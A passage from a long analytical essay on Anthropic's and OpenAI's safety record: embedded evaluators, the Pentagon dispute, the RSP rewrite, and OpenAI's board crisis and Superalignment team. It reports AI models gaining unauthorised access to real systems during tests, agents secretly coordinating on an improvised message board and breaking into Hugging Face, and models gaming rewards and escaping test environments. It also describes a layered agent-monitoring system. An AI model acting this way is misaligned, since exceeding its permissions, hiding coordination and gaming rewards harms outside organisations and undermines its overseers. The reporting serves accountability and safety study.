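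Six METR employees now have desks, company computers and access to internal systems at Anthropic. The company encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic keeps its models' architecture secret from them, partly because evaluators may also work for other labs. It can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in a few narrow categories.

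OpenAI announced its programme a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's staff will review OpenAI's own alignment tests in a six-week pilot (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

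The terms for METR at Anthropic and Apollo Research at OpenAI differ in several ways.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Conversations with staff | Staff may share information as with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; others only with OpenAI's involvement |
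| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Publication | No veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions | Two reports; Apollo Research can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

The rule about conversations could matter a lot. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo Research that a monitoring system stopped working for a week. The evaluators can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they find independent evidence. If OpenAI declines, they can tell the public that it declined and how this limits their conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

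Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, also objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She asked people to imagine an employee who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues and had no access to Slack. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, noted that OpenAI admitted METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

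The critic Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but concluded that it broke Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the four organisations credible but says that Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, since OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings. He is right that this isn't the access an employee has, but most of Anthropic's evaluators don't have that either. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and only METR is in the top one. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports, is in the lowest and needs approval to publish. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research is closest to Anthropic's middle tier.

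Even the best of these arrangements withholds some information from outsiders. In the autumn METR published a long report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and estimated that models were improving at about twice their earlier rate. The report omits some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, including the analysis of what might slow the process down, because Anthropic had them redacted. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the results changed his view only slightly, but that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Anthropic did let METR publish its alarming estimate, which a company that only wanted good publicity would not have allowed.

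OpenAI may have kept part of Altman's pledge mainly for other reasons. When it announced the programme, it said the assessments supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that it and Anthropic had signed in September. California had also just sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and dozens of other incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz found it telling that the company mentioned the accord but not Altman's pledge. Amodei says the accord, which came after his essay, advocates steps similar to his own. As with the scaling policies, an idea that Anthropic had helped to promote became more binding on its rivals once a government took it up.

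### Refusing the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic took a position that other labs stood to lose far more by copying. It refused the Pentagon's demand for a contract without limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. It did not refuse all military work. Goldman cites a Washington Post report that during the dispute the US military was using Anthropic's Claude model, through a targeting system from the software company Palantir, to help choose targets in Iran.

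OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at the end of February. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth said he was declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that can push other military contractors to stop using a company's products.

The two companies disagreed about what OpenAI had accepted. Altman said that its contract also ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and kept people responsible for the use of force. Amodei told his staff, in a memo that soon leaked, that OpenAI's messaging was "mendacious" and "safety theater", and that many of Altman's comments were "straight up lies". He wrote in anger about a competitor that had just won the business Anthropic had lost, so his memo is poor evidence of what the contract allows. Altman's account implies that OpenAI adopted Anthropic's limits, at least on paper, while Amodei's implies that it adopted only the language.

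OpenAI did not copy the refusal itself in either case. The race to the top depends on customers rewarding good practice, and here a very large customer punished it in public. Any executive considering the same position could see what had happened to the first company that took it. The Pentagon also needs only one capable supplier, so a single lab's refusal may mainly change who gets the contract, unless the other labs' models are clearly worse.

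However, Anthropic's business did not obviously suffer. Goldman reported in early March that Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen by 36% in two weeks, to more than $19 billion. Strong demand for its coding models explains at least part of that rise, so nobody can tell from the revenue how many customers approved of the refusal or were put off by it. A rival could reasonably conclude that a lab can survive such a dispute, but that alone would not be a reason to start one.

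Despite the quarrel, Goldman notes, OpenAI and Anthropic have at times tested each other's models before release. These tests take staff time and can embarrass a company, as can the written policies, evaluations for dangerous capabilities and published risk reports that have spread since 2023. But a lab can adopt all of these practices and still sell the same product to the same customers.

Labs have more to lose from embedded evaluators, who learn trade secrets and may publish bad news. OpenAI adopted them in a reduced form, and Anthropic gave only one organisation the full version. The practices that spread least are those that would require a lab to give up a model or a major customer. On the evidence so far, a founder who hopes to change the industry by example can expect rivals to copy her paperwork and many of her tests, but they probably won't follow her in turning down money unless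 a law requires it.

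## Whether Anthropic sped up the race and kept its own rules

Critics accuse Anthropic of pushing labs to build powerful models sooner and of relaxing its own rules once they became hard to keep. A careful new lab that does these things can leave the world in more danger, even if other labs copy its tests and paperwork.

### What the founders built at OpenAI

One critic, who doesn't claim to be balanced, calls the founders moderate accelerationists and starts the case against them with their time at OpenAI. In early 2019 OpenAI's main language model was GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Dario Amodei wanted to make its successor as big as possible by using all 10,000 of the advanced chips that Microsoft was about to supply at once. Researchers then thought a few dozen were a lot. Karen Hao, a journalist and author of a book about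 OpenAI, reports that some colleagues argued for growing more gradually. Amodei thought OpenAI should scale up as fast as it could but wait before releasing the result. The successor, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI offered it to customers in June 2020.

That January, four of Anthropic's seven future founders had published a paper with colleagues on "scaling laws", formulas for how a language model improves with more parameters, data and computing power. An executive could use them to estimate how much better a larger model would be before paying to train it. Kahn writes that Amodei in many ways helped create the race to build ever larger models and data centres.

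Hao's reporting counts against the usual defence that other companies would have done the same anyway. Google's leaders turned down a proposal to pool the company's computing power for one giant model, and changed their minds only when ChatGPT frightened them. Researchers at Meta asked for similar resources and didn't get them. Chinese companies and investors also waited for proof that people would pay. Hao concludes that nobody except OpenAI put unlimited money into scaling before ChatGPT.

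However, Hao also reports that GPT-3 led DeepMind to spend more on language models, two years before ChatGPT. A researcher who moved to DeepMind from OpenAI in 2019 had already circulated a memo arguing for this. So the idea was spreading through publications and job changes, and chips were getting cheaper. Hao's evidence makes a delay of a year or more plausible, but it doesn't show how long the others would have waited.

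Some people at OpenAI thought that waiting would be dangerous. If chips kept improving while nobody built large models, a lab could later scale up very suddenly and give society little time to adapt. Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2021, thinks this effect was real. The critic replies that the supply of hardware isn't fixed, because training large models early also makes chip companies produce more.

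Whoever is right, the founders did this work as OpenAI employees and would have done it whether or not they later founded Anthropic, so it counts against their conduct at OpenAI rather than their decision to leave. ChatGPT, which Hao says set off the spending, came out almost two years after they left. Their years at OpenAI still give a reason to doubt their judgement, because they had expected to build a lead and use the time for safety, but OpenAI's other leaders controlled the release.

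### Holding back Claude in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. In March 2023, Anthropic said it had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude is the clearest case of founding a company changing a release decision. The same people had failed to hold back GPT-3 at OpenAI, but this time they gave up a chance to launch the first popular chatbot. The delay lasted only until a competitor released one. If Claude would have set off the same boom as ChatGPT, Anthropic postponed that boom by about half a year.

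Restraint was also relatively easy in 2022, when Anthropic was small and had no customers to lose. By April 2023 it was telling potential investors that it planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the most powerful AI at the time. The public learned of the plan when journalists obtained the pitch.

### The promise that may not have been one

Anthropic said in March 2023 that it generally kept research on improving its models private because it didn't want to speed up progress in AI. Many people who worried about AI took this to mean it would stay slightly behind the leaders. A year later, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than competing models on most common tests.

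*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors, staff and others the impression that they would release only "second-best" models, and never clearly acknowledged the change. Critics often cite Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, who reportedly understood from Amodei that Anthropic had committed not to meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch.

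Defenders answer that Anthropic's public statements were about staying near the frontier, not behind it, and that Claude 3 did only slightly better than the original GPT-4 on most tests and worse than a later version. According to one person who asked the company, it denied having a policy against releasing models well beyond the state of the art and said it considered Claude 3 noticeably better than anything else available.

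Nobody has published a written promise, and the private assurances are known only second-hand. Most likely, the founders intended to hold back, never made it a rule, and dropped the idea when they needed customers. But the impression that they would hold back helped Anthropic with investors and recruits who feared a race, and Anthropic could easily have corrected it. Amodei had left OpenAI complaining that assurances had meant less than he thought.

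*Anthropic AI made the right call* defends the release of Claude 3 on different grounds. If OpenAI alone had the best model, it could charge high prices, and investors would be eager to fund it. When several companies are comparable, investors can't tell which one will win, and they expect competition to reduce everyone's profits. A strong rival might therefore slow the race by making AI a worse investment.

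Investors have not behaved this way. Kahn cites a forecast that the largest cloud companies would spend up to $400 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and nearly $800 billion in 2029. Amazon committed $8 billion to Anthropic, and Google invested $3 billion in it while building a competing model. Having several contenders seems to have given large companies more ways to invest, though an OpenAI monopoly might have attracted even more money.

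### How fast Anthropic now moves

Anthropic followed OpenAI in its first years, which makes it hard to blame for the speed of the whole field. That changed in 2025. Amodei told Kahn that the company released a significantly better model every three to four months. According to figures both companies gave investors that summer, Anthropic was earning $3.1 billion from businesses that build on its models, compared with $2.9 billion for OpenAI.

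The best evidence on Anthropic's pace comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI that helps with the research, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

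In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is hard to reconcile with a pace of progress that has only doubled. Either the staff overestimate the gain, or much of the extra work does little to improve the next model.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the assessors found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. McCandlish has become more cautious about helping competitors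 since he co-wrote the scaling-law paper in 2020, though secrecy now also protects his company's profits.

Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could miss the acceleration and argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. Anthropic had trained several more capable models without releasing them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed one of them, Model 2, in August and said it had no plans to release it.

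Holding back a model does less to slow the race than it did in 2022. The first Claude could not do much AI research, and keeping it private delayed competition over chatbots. In 2026 an unreleased model can help Anthropic's staff build its successor. Withholding it avoids the risk of misuse by outsiders, but frontier capabilities still advance, and fewer people can see how capable the newest models are.

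None of this isolates Anthropic's effect on the rest of the field. METR studied one company, and OpenAI is also trying to automate its research. If Anthropic had never existed, its founders might still be improving models at OpenAI, and its customers would be paying another company. If Anthropic spends $30 billion in a year, and its investors would otherwise have given $20 billion of that to rival labs, it has added only $10 billion to the race. Nobody knows what share would really have gone to rivals.

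Still, the charge that Anthropic sped up the race is stronger now than it was in 2021. A third lab that trails the leaders can hurry them only by threatening to catch up, whereas a leading lab shows its rivals what is possible and takes their customers until they match it. Anthropic's success since 2025 has very likely made OpenAI and Google work faster.

### The promise to pause

Critics who worry about drift point mainly to Anthropic's responsible scaling policy (RSP). The 2023 version, as quoted by PC Gamer, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with its safety procedures. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 without that commitment.

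Anthropic's old promise always had an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces it to an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Many people missed this clause or thought little of it, and some say Anthropic employees had told them the policy was a binding commitment.

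| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready for the next level of capability | Pause training and deployment | No commitment to pause; Anthropic explains its decision in a Risk Report |
| Competitors are less careful | Start with strict safeguards and possibly loosen them | Start with looser safeguards and tighten them if others do, or if Anthropic has a clear lead |
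| Protection against theft of models by governments | Required at a higher level of capability | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Existing safeguards against biological and chemical weapons | Required | Required, whatever competitors do |
| Plans for future safeguards | Broad standards, mostly undefined | A public roadmap of specific but non-binding goals |

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would convince other companies and governments to act, but its test results were rarely clear. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but even a large laboratory trial didn't show that it was high. It also said that governments had moved slowly and that some of the strictest safeguards were impossible for one company. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, said more bluntly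 that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Futurism.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and is married to Daniela Amodei, added that the old policy distorted Anthropic's view of its own models. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a high threshold, it might have to pause, so employees felt pressure to find that the model hadn't. He didn't think they had made unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure himself.

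His argument also supports the critics. If a company tends to reach the convenient answer whenever its own rules have consequences, an obvious remedy is to let someone else decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic mostly removed the consequences instead, although it also promised outside review of some Risk Reports.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They doubted Anthropic would ever have paused, and preferred an honest policy to a promise it would break. They also valued the Risk Reports, which cover some models Anthropic uses only internally. But they feared that other labs would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They thought that if one company can't realistically stop alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for laws that would stop everyone. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz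 (writing as thezvi) concluded that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments.

Anthropic is probably right that a pause by one lab would do little good if less careful labs carried on, but the same reasoning drives a race to the bottom. Anthropic applied it to future safeguards, not existing ones, and said so openly. Its founders had left OpenAI to show that a lab could behave differently under the same pressure, but they decided that it couldn't in this case.

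### The first threshold after the rewrite

The change soon made a practical difference. Version 3.0 has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research enough to fit two years of progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, into one. If a model crosses it, Anthropic must pursue the relevant goals on its roadmap. Karnofsky understood the old policy to require protection against government-backed thieves at about that point. He thought Anthropic could achieve this in time only by pausing or slowing down drastically.

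In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra said after the organization's larger study that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" itself appeared to have been crossed.

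Anthropic can dispute this because its threshold counts only acceleration caused by AI, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, not all of it. If AI caused two thirds of a rise from 1 to 1.9, it would have raised the pace to only 1.6 times its earlier level. On the other hand, METR compared recent progress with the period just before October 2025. If progress was slower in 2018 to 2024, the threshold would be easier for Anthropic's models to cross. McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands. Under the old policy, the answer could have forced Anthropic to stop training, but now it mainly determines what the company must write and which goals it must work on.

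Anthropic's record with the safeguards it kept is mixed too. It says the RSP pushed it to develop better filters against biological weapons, and that it put them into use in May 2025. That month it also narrowed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, which Anthropic (2026) described as a minor change. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that for the first 11 months the filters did not run on contractors' conversations with Claude, some 133 million in all. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, and Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself. But the filters were still off for these chats in February, when Anthropic cited the filters as a success of the RSP.

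### The intrusions of 2026

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' computer systems without permission. They happened during security tests that an outside partner had built. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the tests connected. On 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its own testing. Anthropic later found a fourth case of its own, from January.

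Anthropic did not catch any of these incidents as they happened. The earliest one it knew of in July had gone unnoticed for about three months. The office of US Representative Casar pointed out that Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In this instance, Anthropic followed OpenAI's good example.

At first Anthropic described the incidents as mostly operational failures and said the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. After a longer investigation, it withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way about strong evidence that the targets were real, and had been willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic published this conclusion and gave METR access to its records and staff for an independent investigation.

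The incidents also suggest that speed can undermine safety inside one company. Anthropic trains its models partly on many practice tasks and rewards success. If a model can succeed by cheating, it may learn to do whatever earns the reward. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that by spring it was creating these tasks faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month and found problems in more than 10%. Human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the automated warnings, and the company suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to the intrusions.

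To test this explanation, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. It had behaved much better before this training. The experiment is good evidence for Amodei's claim that safety researchers need advanced models, because it required a capable model and tasks from actual training runs. But the rush to build such models was partly responsible for the problem it studied.

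### What Anthropic paused

Anthropic slowed parts of its work several times in 2026:

- In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview, after the model began to game its rewards.
- In the spring it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features.
- After the July disclosures it halted outside security tests of unreleased models, and briefly halted its own.
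- It also suspended the riskier training tasks for several weeks. Most had resumed by the end of August, when some still awaited manual review.

These steps took money and time, and a lab that cared only about its lead would have done less. But none of them stopped Anthropic from training more capable models. Model 2 finished training in July, another model in August or September, and a third in September or October. METR found the doubled pace of improvement in the same year. Anthropic later went beyond repairing its process for making models and delayed a new generation of them, by postponing the next model's main training run until January.

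In August Anthropic distinguished pacing within a company from pacing across the industry. It said the first means choosing safety over speed when they conflict, while the second requires governments and companies to work together. By Anthropic's own definition, its pauses show that it will delay a product or a training task to fix a known fault, but not that it would give up its lead because of a danger it could not yet demonstrate.

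### Whether the founding structure made a difference

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation and its Long-Term Benefit Trust could each have made it harder to weaken the RSP. But Anthropic did not mention the trust when it announced the new version or, later, the summer's pauses. The trustees may have examined both decisions and agreed with them, or they may have had little influence. Outsiders can't tell which unless the trustees say what they did.

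Anthropic's public benefit status left its directors free to accept the cost of the pauses. They were equally free to drop the promise to stop, since they could argue that the public would be worse off if Anthropic fell behind.

Critics also doubt that the trust chose the right people. The directors it had elected by 2025 included Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, and Jay Kreps, another technology executive. Neither is known for work on AI safety. Luke Muehlhauser, a director with a background in that field, had left the board.

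The trust gained some power as Anthropic's promises became weaker. Under version 3.0, both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report if Anthropic goes ahead with a model partly because it adds little to the danger competitors' models already pose. This is a sensible place for a check, because a company in a race will be tempted to argue that its rivals are just as dangerous. In April 2026 the trust also gained the right to request outside reviews, approve the reviewers and receive regular briefings.

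Other constraints have had more visible effects. The RSP pushed staff to build the filters, OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records, and METR publicly questioned Anthropic's judgement about the research threshold. Outside reviewers have also won better terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it didn't redact anything. It has given up that veto for METR's embedded evaluators.

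Employees can also press for change from inside. Many of them and some senior leaders signed a letter in the summer calling for more coordination on the pace of AI. Anthropic has a channel for reporting possible breaches of the RSP, which it widened in February. But the channel is useful only for conduct the RSP forbids, and version 3.0 forbids less than earlier versions did.

All these checks will face more commercial pressure if Anthropic sells shares to the public. In early November it was preparing to do so that month, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* said the share offering could be the largest ever. The trustees would still have no financial stake, but if they refused to approve a Risk Report, the resulting delay could cost thousands of new shareholders money.

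## Influence from inside OpenAI after the split

Only about a dozen people left OpenAI with Dario Amodei or soon after him. Others who took the dangers of AI seriously stayed, and more joined later. Some of them gained powers that Amodei had lacked, including enough votes on the board to fire Sam Altman. How they fared is the best evidence on whether Amodei gave up on OpenAI too early.

### The case for staying

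A researcher can make her employer's models safer without changing its whole approach to AI, partly because she can see problems that outsiders can't. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a team there noticed in late May 2026 that an AI agent was using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who dealt with a security incident on 5 July did not know about the board. Six days later, agents broke into Hugging Face. A well-connected colleague could have passed the warning on, which nobody outside the company could have done.

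She can also build safeguards that are cheap enough for a reluctant manager to accept. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the system the company now uses to monitor its agents. Simple detectors check everything a model does and pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the detectors add 1% to the cost of running the model and flag 2% of its activity, and that investigating an action costs ten times as much as running it. The system then adds 21% to the cost of running the model. Improving the detectors so that they flag only 1% would cut the added cost to 11%, and a manager who refused the first version may agree to the second. She needs no authority over releases to do this, but she does need access to the lab's models and logs.

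The most important decisions are rare and often sudden, so someone who wants to influence them has to be inside the company already. One director can decide a board vote, and what happens to a training run can depend on who is on call when an alarm goes off.

Staying also avoids adding a new competitor to the race, and if a researcher resigns, the lab may replace her with someone less worried about safety. But if she stays, her work may help the lab build and sell more capable models. Amodei found it hard to work on safety and capability separately.

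### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had more power over its chief executive than most company boards have. It governed the nonprofit that controlled the business, and investors had bought a share of the profits but could not vote directors out. By November 2023 the board had three members who worked at the company, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and three from outside it, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Four votes made a majority, so the outside directors could dismiss Altman if Sutskever joined them.

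Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. In sworn testimony from October 2025, published as the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said it had not been feasible until several directors left in quick succession and most of the rest were no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman. He therefore could not make use of the board's legal power until its membership happened to change.

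One of the outside directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever for screenshots to support what he had been telling them. Sutskever sent a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He thought Altman should be dismissed. He sent the memo only to the three outside directors, in a disappearing email, because he feared a leak and believed Altman would find a way to stop the discussions if he learned of them. He also wrote a memo criticising Brockman. At the Musk trial in May 2026, he confirmed that he had spent about a year gathering evidence and that he and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had long discussed removing Altman, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

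Murati had supplied most or all of the screenshots, and Sutskever did little to check what she told him. One section of the memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about what a colleague, Jason Kwon, thought of a safety review for GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever never asked Kwon, and he admitted in his deposition that he hadn't known whether Altman supported or opposed the review. He had suggested several people for the directors to talk to, but he didn't recall discussing this with them. When a lawyer asked why he hadn't approached those people himself, he said that it hadn't occurred to him and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

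Still, Sutskever's testimony supports Amodei's complaint that Altman could not be relied on to tell colleagues the truth. Sutskever had sided against Amodei in the 2020 quarrel. His memo criticised Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Amodei's demands to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and he testified that Altman should have rejected them outright. He also had reasons to protect OpenAI, since he still owned a stake in it when he testified and thought it was probably paying his lawyers.

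The four directors dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November, and told the public only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it. Sutskever later said he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed, as Fortune (2026) reported from the trial.

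Microsoft had no vote on Altman's job, but it had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied its computing power. It now offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. An employee who resigned could count on a salary, the same colleagues and plenty of chips. In Klepper and Thompson's model, people leave when the disagreement is worth more than the cost of organising a new firm, and Microsoft had offered to pay that cost. Employees also had money at stake. Investors had been about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt.

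Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that destroying OpenAI would be consistent with the mission. Her position made sense for the board of a charity with a duty to humanity, but it was a poor threat. If OpenAI had collapsed, most of its staff would have gone on building the same models at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority. The threat also required the directors to agree that they were willing to let OpenAI collapse, and Sutskever's answer at that point was "definitely 'No'".

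That weekend the directors discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of OpenAI. Sutskever recalled a call in which Anthropic's side, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, expressed excitement but also raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly. He didn't know what the obstacles were. Microsoft may have been one, if it held the veto over mergers that Amodei's notes describe. Sutskever was unhappy about the idea of a merger and said the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. According to Marketing AI Institute, Toner has publicly disputed this, saying that she wasn't the one who arranged the call and that the others did not support a merger.

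The founders' departure probably made the board's task harder. If the Amodeis had still been senior figures at OpenAI, the directors might have had a successor whom many researchers already followed. Instead, the Amodeis were running a competitor, so employees could easily see appointing either of them as a takeover. But Altman might also have pushed them out by then.

Altman was chief executive again within five days. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw an investigation by a law firm. In March 2024 OpenAI said the firm had found that the directors acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. It also said that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. Tech Brew notes that the investigation produced no written report, so outsiders know its findings only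 from OpenAI.

The board could choose the chief executive but couldn't make the staff work for that person, so the directors needed to explain their decision to keep them. This was hard because, as Toner testified at the trial, there was "no one single cause", only a pattern of problems with Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. The directors had kept the evidence among themselves and had not checked it well enough to defend it in public. Sutskever thought they had rushed because they were inexperienced. A better-prepared board might have won over more of the staff, but it would still have had to beat Microsoft's offer to hire them.

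Sutskever also came to doubt how much changing leaders can achieve. He testified that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be very good at handling power, and that choosing that person will be like choosing between politicians. If he is right, founding a new lab doesn't avoid the problem either.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI publicly promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then, to be used over four years on the problem of controlling AI far more capable than people. Safety researchers rarely get a public promise of resources. Sutskever and Jan Leike, another senior researcher, led the team.

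One of the half-dozen people interviewed for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. If the company had secured 100 units of computing a year, the team could expect 20 units in its first year if the promise meant 20% annually, or 5 if it meant 20% spread evenly over the four years. If OpenAI planned to deliver most of it in the fourth year, the team might get only 1 or 2 at first. Even on the most generous reading, the team's share would have shrunk as OpenAI grew, because the promise covered only the computing the company had secured by July 2023. If capacity grew fivefold, 20 units would be 4% of the new total.

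All of Kahn's sources said the team never got close to 20%. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI could claim that this met the loosest reading of its promise, since three years remained, but it closed the team before the first year was over.

The refusals came through ordinary budgeting. OpenAI divided its computing power between teams every quarter, and a team that needed more in between could ask for extra. The company routinely refused such requests from Superalignment, Sutskever's team. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the decisions. Altman was not the only obstacle, since the executives who made these decisions included Murati, who also helped Sutskever document Altman's dishonesty.

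In December 2023, the team did publish one substantial set of experiments on using a less powerful model to control a more powerful one. One of Kahn's sources said that a shortage of chips prevented its more ambitious work. Five said the shortage got worse after the fight over Altman, when Sutskever stopped working at the company and the team lost the only member with enough standing to argue successfully for chips. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. Both accounts suggest that the team depended far more on Sutskever's influence than on the written promise. He used up that influence in November, so the attempt to use formal power made it harder for the team to get the resources it needed.

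Sutskever's departure became public in May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. OpenAI then told the remaining members of their team, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and struggling for computing power. He thought OpenAI should spend much more of its effort on security, monitoring, alignment and other preparation for the next generations of models. He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

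OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and Brockman replied to Leike on X that they were grateful to him and that safety work had to keep up with each new model. As reported, they did not say how much computing power his team had received. They said they wanted to concentrate on testing models under development and do less theoretical work on models that did not exist yet. That was a serious disagreement about research, and if they were right, Superalignment deserved less computing power than OpenAI had promised. But the promise was less than a year old, and they could have withdrawn it openly. They also wrote that OpenAI might delay releases until it reached its safety bar, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

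Leike joined Anthropic the same month to continue the research. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed him there in August, while Sutskever started his own company. Anthropic's founders had given safety researchers another place to work, with frontier models and leaders who wanted their research. That should have made Leike's threat to leave more credible. But in Gehlbach's model, the employer must also lose something when the person leaves, and OpenAI's managers don't seem to have expected his departure to delay any product. By contrast, more than 700 employees had threatened to leave six months earlier, which would have left the company with almost nobody to build its products.

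In posts after resigning, Leike asked his former colleagues to change the company's culture and wrote "I am counting on you" (Goldman, 2024), but he did not tell them to resign too.

### Two pauses and a shelved model

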